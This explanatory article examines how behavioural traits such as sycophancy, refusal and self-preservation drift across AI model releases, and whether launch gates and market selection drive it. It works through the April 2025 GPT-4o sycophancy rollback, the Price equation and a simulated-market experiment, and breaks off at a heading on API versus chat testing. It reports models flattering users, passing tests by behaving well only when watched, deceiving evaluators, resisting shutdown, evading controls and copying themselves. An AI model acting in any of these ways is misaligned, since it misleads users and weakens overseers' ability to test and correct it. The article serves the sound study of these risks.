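# Measuring how behavioral traits change across successive AI model releases, and whether selection causes it

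## How model versions are chosen, and why that could change their behavior

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each run on a large language model, a neural network that produces text. Their developers replace these models often. They train many versions, test them, release a few and discard the rest. The versions differ in knowledge and ability, and also in behavior. For example, one version may agree with mistaken users more readily than its predecessor did, and another may refuse more requests. A trait is a behavioral tendency that researchers can score for each version. Trait drift is a lasting change in a trait across versions, whatever the cause.

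Selection is one possible cause of behavioral change across model versions. Developers keep the versions that do well in evaluations, user trials and the market. If those versions tend to have more of some trait than the ones they drop, the average level of that trait rises, even if nobody intended it. Animal breeders and evolutionary biologists have long studied this process. Its effect is harder to isolate in language models because developers also retrain the model between versions, which can change a trait even without selection.

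Researchers and developers worry about four traits in particular. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as a single-minded pursuit of human approval. Persuasiveness is how far a model's messages shift what people believe or intend to do. A refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines, whether they are harmful or only look harmful. Self-preservation is a tendency to resist being shut down, replaced or retrained. Sycophancy is the trait most clearly linked to selection, because much of the evidence developers use to choose between versions comes from users.

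### How a developer makes a version

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict how documents such as news articles or forum threads continue. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, calls the result a base model. It says developers pretrain this way because accurate prediction forces the network to learn rich patterns of thought, though a text predictor is not their ultimate goal. A base model also picks up bad habits from its training text. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists cheating, bias, deception and overconfidence among them.

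Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the steps for ChatGPT. Engineers first fine-tune the model on a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and the model is updated to make highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with OpenAI's published rules for model behavior (the Model Spec) and whether users like the answer. The relative weights of these signals shape the model's final behavior.

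A model version's training recipe is the data, reward signals, methods and instructions used to train it. Developers change recipes constantly, often without changing the product's name. Between May 2024 and the spring of 2025, OpenAI released five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, all under the same name. For each update, staff tested many minor adjustments separately and then merged them into a single model.

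### From candidate to release

A finished candidate must pass a series of checks, or launch gates, before release. OpenAI's gates in early 2025 are the best documented. Offline evaluations ran the candidate on fixed sets of prompts covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Experts inside the company also talked to it, which staff called a "vibe check". Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with direct harms by malicious users, and tests for hallucination and deception served mainly to track progress. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test in which it gave the candidate to a small number of users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between paired answers and their usage with those of other users.

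The number of gates has since grown. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes a path from sandboxed research to internal deployment, where staff test a model's alignment and monitor its behavior, and then to external deployment. The gates still cover some traits better than others. In a governance framework from May 2026, OpenAI estimated the severity and probability of harm from weapons-related uses, cyberattacks and loss of control, but described its approach to harmful manipulation as in its early stages. Such gaps matter for trait drift because a trait that no gate measures can still rise or fall if it is tied to something that a gate does measure.

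Selection continues after release. Users and businesses choose among rival models, developers retire versions that few people want, and a successful version often serves as the starting point or template for the next, so successive versions form a lineage. Market selection alone can change traits, at least in the laboratory. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) placed agents running on one unchanging model in a simulated market for arithmetic answers. They charged agents for each unit of text they produced and replaced bankrupt agents with altered copies of profitable ones. Accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, although the market put no price on accuracy.

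### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

One launch shows the whole process, including its failure, and there are two accounts of it, one from OpenAI and one from journalists. The journalists' account, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees for a New York Times investigation.

By April 2025, the share of people who returned to ChatGPT daily or weekly had become an important measure for the product team. For that month's update, engineers built many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different recipes, and OpenAI kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations. It then tested these with users. According to four employees, users preferred the responses of a version that staff called HH and were more likely to come back to it each day.

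HH combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI later concluded that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. To illustrate with invented numbers, an honest correction might score 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.2 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If only the primary signal counts, the correction scores higher, 1.0 to 0.6. If the two signals carry equal weight, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.75 to 0.6, and training starts to favor it even though the primary signal hasn't changed.

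The offline evaluations and the A/B test looked good, but none of the launch evaluations measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a slightly different account, reporting that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and to prolong conversations. They also report, citing three employees, that the team opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. According to both accounts, the company weighed the testers' doubts against the favorable numbers and launched.

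The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday, April 25. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. Users complained at once about unearned praise. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. On Monday, April 28, it began a full return to the previous version, which took about a day. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback.

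The version OpenAI rolled back to, a late-March release called GG, was already somewhat sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that GPT-4o had become "too sycophantic and annoying", as Goldman reported in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (2025). In his own post, Altman attributed the problem to the last couple of updates, one of which was GG. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company did not want to go back further because GG had brought gains in mathematics, science and coding. If that is right, OpenAI kept a somewhat sycophantic version in service because of its other abilities. Biologists call this pattern a correlated response, in which a trait changes because it is tied to another trait that selection favors.

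### Approval as a reward and approval as a gate

User approval affected the April update in two ways. During training, thumbs-up data served as a reward, which changed the network so that flattering responses became more likely. In the A/B test, approval helped decide which finished candidate the public would get, without changing the candidates themselves. Only the A/B test was selection among versions. The effect of the reward is transmission change, the change between a version and its successor that comes from retraining.

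It can be impossible to distinguish the effects of selection from those of a change in training by querying only the released models. Suppose the current version agrees with 14% of users' false claims. In one case, its developer trains five candidates with rates of 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18%, and releases the most agreeable one because users in the A/B test like it best. In another, the developer adds a thumbs-up reward to training, all five candidates come out at 18%, and the developer picks one for its coding score. The rate in released models rises from 14 to 18% in both cases, and the evidence that would distinguish them is in the four unreleased candidates.

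Hill and Valentino-DeVries point to training, the reward route, as the source of the sycophancy in April 2025. OpenAI had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Selection at the gate also contributed, because OpenAI could have kept the existing version but chose the noticeably more sycophantic one, citing users' positive reactions. It is unknown whether the earlier choice of HH over its rivals also favored sycophancy. Neither account gives sycophancy scores for the losing candidates, which may have been about equally sycophantic if they all trained on the same thumbs-up signal. The reversal was also a round of selection, this time against sycophancy. In under a week, user approval had helped launch a version and user complaints had helped remove it, so treating "what users want" as a steady push in one direction would be too simple.

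A reward acts on response after response and can build up a behavior that was rare in the model when training began, whereas a gate can only accept or reject the models that the recipes produce. This difference affects the remedy. A developer who finds a bad reward signal can remove it, but if the launch metrics favor flattery, they will still favor the more flattering of any two candidates under every later recipe.

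In practice, training and selection are not fully separate. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, an essay on a forum for AI alignment research, objects to treating training signals and held-out checks as separate, since most training objectives already contain many rough proxies for good behavior. Developers also use what they learn from release checks to change how they train later models. After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy evaluations to its launch process, and for GPT-5, released in August 2025, it also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the score on a fixed set of prompts fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the new main model, and that in early A/B tests sycophancy was 69% less prevalent among free users and 75% less among paying ones. Most of that drop presumably came from training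 directly against sycophancy, but OpenAI had also begun screening for it at launch in the same months.

Release gates can also favor traits that nobody would knowingly approve. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a theoretical essay, points out that testing a model between training and deployment adds a selection pressure separate from the training reward. A model that only seeks reward may reveal this when testers offer a reward for bad behavior. A model whose goals depend on being deployed has a reason to behave well during testing, so it is less likely to fail. However, such a model might lack the skill to keep this up, or the developer's tools might be good enough to detect it. The argument applies to self-preservation, which is harder to measure across versions if models can recognize that they are being tested (evaluation awareness). The essay predicts what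 selection could do, but gives no observed case of a released model that passed testing in this way.

### How strong a filter is A/B testing?

The general argument about release approval comes from the AI researcher Daniel Paleka, who noticed that people had paid little attention to OpenAI's admission that the A/B users liked the April model. Paleka argues that developers of consumer software try an update on a sample of users and extend it to everyone only if the metrics hold up. He thinks the metrics that count most are probably retention and engagement, because helpfulness is harder to measure and less closely tied to revenue. If updates were random mutations of the model and the software around it, this procedure would be an evolutionary algorithm in the strict sense, because changes that raise retention would survive and the others would disappear. It would also resemble a crude form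 of reinforcement learning in which each update, rather than each response, receives a reward of 0 or 1.

The filter can work even though real updates aren't random, because it requires only that updates have side effects. Nearly all updates have them, even when engineers design the change for a narrow purpose. For example, a line added to a system prompt to handle one rare case changes how the model processes every other query. Some side effects will bring users back by helping them, but others will bring them back without helping. Paleka's examples of the second kind include leaving misconceptions uncorrected, ending answers with a needless follow-up question, and avoiding "I don't know" because the user might then try a competitor.

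Paleka also gives the main reason for doubt. A yes-or-no A/B test yields one bit of information per proposed update, which is very little optimization compared with a training run that rates one response after another, so Paleka did not expect such testing to have played a major role in shaping model behavior so far. Paleka was concerned about the future. Paleka counted five announced updates that affected one person's use of ChatGPT in October 2025 alone, and in September 2025 OpenAI had bought Statsig, which makes an A/B testing platform.

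The one-bit limit restricts how precisely a gate can steer a trait, but it is less informative about how far a single decision can move one. One bit is enough to determine which of two candidates hundreds of millions of people will use, even if the two differ greatly in sycophancy, whereas a hundred tests will accomplish little if the candidates hardly differ. The effect therefore depends on how much candidates vary in the trait and how closely the trait correlates with the metric. Developers seldom publish either quantity.

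Commercial pressure on release decisions continued after the April episode. Some users found GPT-5 cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told all employees that the safer model was not connecting with users, declared a "Code Orange", and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Such a target gives a company a reason to prefer whichever candidate brings users back, but it is not evidence that the candidates OpenAI released afterwards were more sycophantic than the ones it dropped.

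Traits do shift over the longer run. In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, Parikh (2026) ran identical tests on models from four years of releases and found that whether a model holds its position under pressure depends on its generation, while how it does so depends on the lab that built it. The pattern by generation could come from launch gates that favored firmer models. It could equally come from every lab learning to train against caving in, or, if the series is short enough, from luck. A trend over many releases is therefore not enough to show that selection changed the trait.

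## What selection would predict, and how to write it down

Selection can act on a population, living or not, if its members differ, their successors resemble them, and some members leave more successors than others. The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin described these conditions in 1970, and Pilgrim and colleagues apply them to AI systems under the names variation, heredity and differential propagation. If any condition fails, selection cannot build up a trait over successive versions, although something else may.

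### The three conditions in model development

Variation means the candidates score differently on the trait. Developers create variation when they try several training recipes, and without it a launch gate can't select on the trait.

Heredity means that a model version resembles its predecessor more than it resembles other versions. A version can inherit a trait when developers continue training the older model, or when they train a new model on the older model's answers. Reward signals and system prompts kept across versions can also pass traits on. Heredity is probably the least certain of the three conditions, because a developer may train a new base model from scratch and then push it toward the same written rules as before, which could erase whatever the last gate favored.

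Outsiders usually can't tell how much a model took from its predecessor. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) proposes that developers of high-impact AI agents keep lineage records that include system prompts, model merges, reward models and deployment settings.

Differential propagation means that some versions leave more successors than others. For selection to change a trait, this success has to correlate with the trait. Researchers also have to choose a measure of success, which could be passing a gate, winning users or serving as the starting point for later models. These measures can conflict. A version with hundreds of millions of users has no successors if its developer builds the next model from a different line. Because the choice of measure can change the result, researchers should make it before the analysis.

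### The Price equation

The population geneticist George Price published an equation in the early 1970s that divides the change in an average trait into two parts, one due to selection and one due to differences between parents and offspring. For model versions it is:

change in mean z = Cov(w, z) / mean w + E(w × Δz) / mean w

Here z is a version's score on the trait, and w is its success, measured by the number or weight of its successors. Δz is the successor's score minus the version's own score, and E means the average over all versions. Cov(w, z) is the covariance, the average of (w − mean w) × (z − mean z). It is positive when versions with more of the trait tend to be more successful. Dividing by mean w makes success relative, so the result stays the same if every version has twice as many successors.

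The selection term, Cov(w, z) / mean w, equals the selection differential, which is the average trait of the versions a developer keeps, weighted by their success, minus the average trait of all the candidates. The transmission term, E(w × Δz) / mean w, is the average change due to retraining, also weighted by success.

The equation is bookkeeping. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) derives it in two steps. The first step weights each type of system by its relative success and averages the trait under the new weights. The selection term is this new average minus the old one. The second step replaces each type's trait score with the average score of its offspring, which adds the transmission term.

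Suppose three models agree with 40%, 50% and 60% of users' false claims, and the more sycophantic models are more successful. The developer also trains each successor to be less sycophantic, which lowers that rate of agreement by 5 percentage points.

| Model | Sycophancy | Weight of successors (w) | Sycophancy of successors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0.5 | 35% |
| B | 50% | 1 | 45% |
| C | 60% | 1.5 | 55% |

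Mean success is 1 and mean sycophancy is 50%. The covariance is (−0.5 × −10 + 0 × 0 + 0.5 × 10) / 3, so selection adds 3.3 points. Retraining removes 5 points from each successor, which makes the transmission term −5. The average therefore falls by 1.7 points, to 48.3%. A falling average can hide selection for the trait. In this example, sycophancy would start to rise if the developer stopped correcting for it.

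The transmission term gives more weight to successful models, so the effect of a correction depends on which models the developer corrects. Taking 10 points off model C alone would lower the average as much as taking 5 off all three, since C accounts for half of the successors. The term also includes the effect of weak heredity. If retraining had instead moved every successor halfway back to 50%, selection would still have added 3.3 points, but retraining would have removed half of that gain.

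For a launch gate, w is 1 for the candidate that the developer releases and 0 for the others. The five candidates in the earlier example have sycophancy rates from 10 to 18%, with an average of 14%. If the developer releases the most sycophantic one, the selection term is 18 minus 14, or 4 percentage points. If a new recipe has brought all five to 18%, the selection term is zero.

The Price equation holds for any set of numbers, so a positive selection term doesn't establish that the trait caused the success. A developer might keep the most sycophantic candidate because it writes the best code. With only a few versions, luck can also produce a large covariance, so researchers need statistical tests against chance.

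Selection may not make models better at whatever developers select for. If offspring are exact copies of their parents and the trait is success itself, average success can't fall, because the transmission term is zero and the selection term is the variance of success divided by its mean, which can't be negative. The geneticist Ronald Fisher proved a similar result in 1930. But retrained models are far from exact copies, and Harris shows that when successors can differ greatly from their parents, average success may fall indefinitely.

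### An experiment with and without selection

Pilgrim and colleagues created a population that meets all three conditions, and a version of it without selection. Each run had 20 agents and lasted 25 rounds. All the agents used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts. In each round, every agent answered the same arithmetic question, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). To make a new agent, the researchers had the model rewrite an existing agent's prompt "with variation", so each new agent inherited a modified prompt.

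In the two market conditions, agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for each answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy market, a wrong answer brought a fine of 500, so an agent had to get four out of five questions right to break even. The token market had no fine, but each token of output (a word or piece of a word) cost one unit. An agent that wrote 309 tokens per answer, the average in the first round, lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth. A rewritten copy of one of the five most profitable survivors replaced each bankrupt agent.

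The neutral condition had no money. In each round the researchers removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of other agents, also chosen at random. They ran each condition ten times.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Token market | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
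| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

The agents cannot have planned any of this, because they did not know the payment rule, received no feedback and had no memory of earlier rounds. The model that rewrote the prompts didn't know the rule either.

Accuracy rose by 29 points in the neutral condition, which had no selection. With ten runs, this rise was not statistically significant and may have been luck. Alternatively, the model may have tended to add instructions encouraging fuller answers whenever it rewrote a prompt, which would be a transmission change. A researcher with only the accuracy market's results would have credited selection with a gain of 57 points, but the gain relative to the neutral condition was 27 points. In the token market, the same comparison makes selection look stronger, because accuracy finished 27 points below its starting point but 57 points below the neutral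 level.

Pilgrim and colleagues attribute three of the four changes in the markets to selection. The exception is the rise in token use in the accuracy market, which did not differ significantly from the neutral result. Commercial releases have no comparable control, because developers don't randomly choose which models to release.

The fall in accuracy in the token market is a correlated response. The model does arithmetic better when it writes out its steps, so agents with short answers were usually less accurate. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between token use and accuracy was 0.82. It was nearly as high in the neutral condition, at 0.78, so the link was a property of the model rather than a result of selection. By the last rounds, prompts in the token market contained lines such as "You are a silent calculator", while those in the accuracy market included instructions to double-check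 the work.

A researcher who knows how two traits are correlated among candidates can predict which way one will move when a developer selects for the other. If friendlier candidates also agreed with more false claims, selecting for friendliness would increase sycophancy, even if no user wanted flattery.

Pilgrim and colleagues also traced every agent back to one of the 20 founders of its run. By the last round, an average of 1.3 founding lineages survived in the token market, compared with 5.1 in the accuracy market and 6.7 in the neutral condition. In eight of the ten token-market runs, every remaining agent descended from a single founder. But the neutral condition also lost about two-thirds of its lineages, so the disappearance of most model lines is weak evidence of selection. Shared ancestry also makes agents within a run resemble each other, so the researchers counted each run, rather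 than each agent, as one observation. Releases from the same developer are related in a similar way.

The experiment does not show how often real markets change a trait that they do not reward. The researchers tested a single model on one kind of task, after adjusting settings such as the population size in a pilot. The prompts evolved while the network stayed fixed. Nobody intervened when accuracy collapsed, whereas a developer would presumably notice if its product got nine out of ten answers wrong.

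### When deception spreads along with capability

An unwanted trait can also arise because evaluators reward it by mistake. Harris models AI systems that design their own successors while people decide how much computing power to give each system's descendants, and treats this allocation as the system's fitness. Biological mutations are mostly small and roughly reversible, but an AI system might design a successor that barely resembles it, so Harris represents the possible designs as a tree in which a lineage can't return to an earlier design.

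Average fitness in this model rises to the highest reachable level if fitness has an upper limit and every system has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy. Locked copies produce only copies of themselves, which preserves the fitness the population has already reached. A developer that keeps an old version and can return to it, as OpenAI did in April 2025, has a loosely similar safeguard.

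Harris then divides fitness into two parts that add together, one from real capability and one from deceiving human evaluators. A system can have any amount of either. Under the same assumptions as before, selection drives both to their maximum, so greater capability does not displace deception. As an invented example, suppose a system can gain up to 10 units of computing power through capability and up to 2 more through deception. The most capable honest system gets 10 and an equally capable deceptive one gets 12, so the deceptive system's descendants eventually make up almost the entire population.

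This result depends on deception being rewarded. If evaluators usually caught it and cut off the systems responsible, honest systems would be rewarded most, and selection would favor honesty under the same mathematics. Harris suggests basing the allocation on automated measures such as task benchmarks, which would remove the reward for fooling people, although systems might still exploit flaws in the benchmarks. The model leaves out communication between AI systems and how people change their behavior in response to what they see, both of which could matter a great deal when the trait is deception.

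The remedy depends on how the selection pressure arises. In Harris's model, the pressure would end if evaluators could recognize deception. The token market involved no deception, so to end the pressure there, the researchers would have had to put a price on accuracy as well.

### Are AI systems evolving or being bred?

Pilgrim and colleagues note that the debate over AI evolution has been largely abstract. One side expects competition to favor deceptive and self-preserving systems. The other thinks people are breeding AI for usefulness, much as they bred dogs and cattle.

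Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that rivalry between companies and between militaries will favor selfish systems, meaning ones that spread at the expense of human interests. An agent ordered never to break the law has fewer options than one ordered not to get caught, so the second agent will generally perform better, and organizations that want to beat their rivals will adopt it. Agents will also tend to develop self-preservation, because they can achieve their goals only while they keep functioning. Hendrycks adds that the speed of evolution depends on the number of generations, and that AI generations can be very short.

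The evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels took up the argument in the journal PNAS in April 2026. They distinguish a "breeder" scenario, in which people control which systems reproduce, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which selection arises without human control. They consider even the breeder scenario risky. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's summary, *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, they argue that thousands of years of breeding made animals easier to control, but developers select AI for intelligence, which makes it better at deceiving people and escaping control. Imperfect controls also select for systems that evade them, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

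In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2025) accept that AI development meets a minimal definition of natural selection. They compare it to domestication because the people doing the selecting have foresight and may want docile, obedient systems. On this view, even intense market competition need not favor selfish systems. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could be very dangerous if they "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

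PNAS published a commentary by Boudry on the Müller paper in July 2026. The longer version, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, responds to the point that many different people and companies now select AI systems. Boudry compares these people and companies to the thousands of breeders who produced today's crops and dogs, and argues that their varied aims make it less likely that one selfish type will emerge everywhere. Boudry also points out that chess computers became far stronger than any human without becoming harder to control. That comparison is of limited help with language models, which, unlike chess programs, can influence the people who judge them.

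These accounts predict opposite trends in deception and self-preservation. If Hendrycks and the Müller group are right, versions with more of these traits should do better at launch gates or in the market, and the traits should increase unless retraining suppresses them. If Boudry and Friederich are right, such versions should do worse, and the traits should decline or stay rare. Measuring sycophancy would not help decide between the accounts. Boudry describes a strong pressure for AI to be helpful and obedient, even to the point of sycophancy, so a thoroughly domesticated model might flatter its users too.

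Boudry offers as evidence that developers respond to apparent deception by retraining models and selecting against it in later releases, and that newer models score better on alignment tests. But in the Price equation, retraining belongs to the transmission term, while selection against deception belongs to the selection term. Even if retraining caused the entire decline in deception, the market could still favor deceptive models, just as selection favored sycophancy in the three-model example while sycophancy fell. Scores could also improve because models had learned to recognize the tests.

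In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) defend their view of the breeder scenario. They argue that people will have to judge increasingly complex systems by their outward behavior, which makes rare but catastrophic failures hard to find, and that a trade-off between usefulness and controllability makes the problem worse. Deception could give AI systems leverage over people whether it came from evolution or from training. They also cite studies in which AI systems copied themselves without instructions to do so, though they acknowledge that this behavior was not a product of evolution. Those studies bear on whether an ecosystem scenario is possible, but provide little evidence about which traits launch gates favor.

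Boudry answered again, in *What Does AI Want?*, that breeders have always judged animals by outward traits, without understanding the underlying genetics. Boudry also argues that deceiving people doesn't serve a deployed language model's own interests, because whether it is propagated doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. Heylighen (2026) similarly argues, in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, that organisms evolved a drive to maintain themselves, whereas language models produce outputs for people's purposes and have no such drive.

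Both arguments concern what present models want, but selection requires only that versions with more of a trait be kept more often. Boudry's claim about propagation is also too strong for the period before release, when whether a candidate is kept can depend on what testers and users in A/B tests think of it. In April 2025, a model that flattered people reached the public partly because users preferred it. There is no comparable case for deception or self-preservation, and Boudry is right that an evolutionary explanation would have to show deceptive versions outcompeting honest ones over many generations.

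Breeders often changed traits they did not intend to change, so the comparison with domestication is also less reassuring than it may appear. Charles Darwin distinguished "methodical" selection, in which breeders pursue a goal, from "unconscious" selection, in which they have none. According to *The concepts of “domestication” and “artificial selection”*, Darwin thought that unconscious selection was fundamental to domestication. Unintended effects can be good as well as bad. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) finds that competition between models can favor those that represent the world more accurately, given variation and heredity.

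### Selection signatures

A selection signature is a pattern that selection predicts and that chance or changed training would not easily produce. None of the signatures below is conclusive alone, because each has at least one other possible explanation.

- The trait goes with success. Candidates that a developer keeps should have more of the trait, on average, than those it drops, and versions with more of it should gain more users or successors. This is the most direct signature, because it is the selection term itself. It can still mislead if some other quality, such as coding ability, caused the success.

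- Independent lineages move the same way. If users everywhere reward flattery, models from several developers should become more sycophantic, even though their recipes differ. Luck would be unlikely to push them all in one direction. However, developers read the same research and sometimes train on each other's outputs, so their models may be less independent than they seem.

- The effect is larger where user approval counts for more. A consumer chatbot that has to pass an A/B test should change more than a model that businesses choose for its price and accuracy. The comparison is fair only if training is similar, because developers of consumer products may also use approval as a reward during training.

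- Untargeted traits move too. In the token market, accuracy fell along with token use. Retraining can also have broad side effects, so movement in an untargeted trait is not enough. The evidence is stronger if researchers first measure how the traits are correlated among candidates, predict the direction and rough size of the change, and then find it.

- The trait returns after correction. A developer may train a model to be less sycophantic but continue to choose releases by the same user metrics. If those metrics favor flattery, sycophancy should creep back over later versions. A lasting improvement would suggest that the pressure was weak, unless the developer had also changed the gate, as OpenAI did when it added sycophancy tests after April 2025. A later recipe could also bring the trait back without any help from selection.

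- The spread between models narrows. This is the signature of stabilizing selection, which favors a middle level of a trait. Users may dislike a model that refuses too much, while regulators and the press object to one that refuses too little. Suppose three models refuse 2, 10 and 18% of requests and have success weights of 0.5, 2 and 0.5. The covariance is zero and the average stays at 10%, but the standard deviation, a measure of spread, falls from 6.5 to 4.6 points. A flat average can therefore conceal strong selection. Developers who copy one another's recipes would also produce a narrower spread, as would a test on which most models score close to 0 or 100%.

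## Building a series of versions that can be compared

A researcher looking for any of these signatures needs trait scores from a test that stayed the same while the versions changed. A change between versions in the model behind a given name, the hidden instructions sent with each request, the settings, the prompts, or the judge model (a language model that scores the answers) can look like trait drift. The first widely read attempt to track ChatGPT over time also showed how much the choice of questions matters.

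### The prime-number test of 2023

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. A snapshot is a dated version that the developer promises not to change. In one test, they asked the models to think step by step and say whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had got worse.

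But all 500 numbers were prime, as Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* They tested the same snapshots on 500 composite numbers from the same range. Each was the product of two primes and had no factor below 30, so a model couldn't get the answer from the last digit. The March version of GPT-4 called almost every number prime, and the June version called almost every number composite. GPT-3.5 switched the other way. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four snapshots were mostly guessing and about equally bad at the task.

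Suppose one version calls 97.6% of numbers prime and another calls only 2.4% prime, regardless of whether the numbers are prime. The first scores 97.6% on primes and 2.4% on composites, so it scores 50% on an even mix of the two. The second also scores 50% on the mix. On primes alone, their scores differ by 95 points, even though neither version can tell primes from composites.

When Chen and colleagues added composite numbers to the test in a revised version of the paper, GPT-4's accuracy still fell sharply, from 84% for the March version to 51% for the June version. Part of this drop comes from how the model answered. The June version mostly did not follow the instruction to think step by step, and the average answer to the original questions shrank from 821 characters to 4. The revised test also included easy composites such as 16,450, which the March version answered correctly by identifying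 the number as even.

In another test in the revised paper, Chen and colleagues asked the models to count the "happy numbers" in a short interval, a task that takes repeated simple arithmetic. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% in March to 35.2% in June. Without that instruction, it rose from 27.0% to 32.0%, so the drop came mainly from a change in how GPT-4 responded to the instruction.

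The same mistake is easy to make with sycophancy. Suppose an old version agrees with 40% of users' false claims and 95% of their true ones, and a new version agrees with 20% and 75%. The new version agrees 20 percentage points less often with both kinds of claim and is no better at telling them apart, but a test with only false claims would make it look as if sycophancy had halved. Every trait test therefore needs control items on which the opposite answer is right.

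### Which versions belong in one series

Developers sell several sizes of model at once, and the names don't always show which model succeeded which. OpenAI recommends that customers replace GPT-5 with GPT-6.1 Sol, and the much smaller GPT-5 nano with GPT-6 Luna. It also recommends replacing GPT-4o with GPT-6 Luna, which costs $0.10 per million input tokens, compared with $2 for GPT-6 Sol. A researcher who followed these recommendations from GPT-4o would move from a flagship to a budget model and might mistake the effect of size for a trend. If a trait jumps where the series changes tier, and there is no similar jump in series that stay within one tier, the change may reflect size.

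Which versions to compare depends on the hypothesis. To test whether user approval favors sycophancy, the best series is the successive default consumer models, because A/B tests help select them. Developers sometimes show which model they regard as another's successor. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, it moved existing conversations to GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4 Thinking or GPT-5.4 Pro, depending on which GPT-5.1 variant the user had chosen.

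Before they see any scores, researchers should also set a rule for which versions to include. Short-lived versions are easy to miss and can be among the most informative. The sycophantic GPT-4o of April 2025 lasted only a few days. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company withdrew a snapshot of o4-mini in June 2025, less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected more content flags. A series with one version per quarter would probably include neither.

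### Snapshots and moving endpoints

Programs use a model by sending requests to a named endpoint in an application programming interface (API). Some names always lead to the same snapshot, but others lead to whichever one the developer currently prefers, so the model can change while the name stays the same. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that the company pointed the name chat-latest to a new snapshot four times between June 24 and November 24, 2026. Someone who tested chat-latest in June and again in December would have tested different models.

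In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues caught one of these changes while auditing how ChatGPT responds to delusional and conspiratorial thinking. Kimi K2, an openly available Chinese model, played a trusting and suggestible user in 56 conversations of 20 turns each, starting from 14 opening messages on subjects such as vaccine conspiracies and signs of mania. ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 each answered every opening message once through the API and once in the chat interface. Two research assistants and a GPT-5 judge looked for four negative behaviors, including sycophancy and reinforcing delusions, and four positive ones, including pushing back and suggesting outside help. They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3.

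The researchers compared their API results from early October 2025 with mid-August results on the same 14 openings. The endpoint gpt-5-chat-latest showed roughly ten times as much negative behavior as positive in August, but more positive than negative in October. The results for ChatGPT-4o hardly changed, so a change in the test itself is unlikely to explain the reversal. On October 3, OpenAI had begun rolling out an update that trained GPT-5 Instant to respond better to signs of distress, but only the timing connects that update to the reversal.

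A model's outputs can change even when its name seems to refer to a fixed version. On September 25, 2026, OpenAI fixed a bug that had impaired how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna processed images, and advised customers with image inputs to rerun their evaluations. Researchers can detect such changes by sending the same few dozen prompts to every endpoint at regular intervals. If the answers differ more between dates than between repeat runs on the same day, the endpoint has changed, and the later scores should start a new entry in the series.

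### API or chat interface

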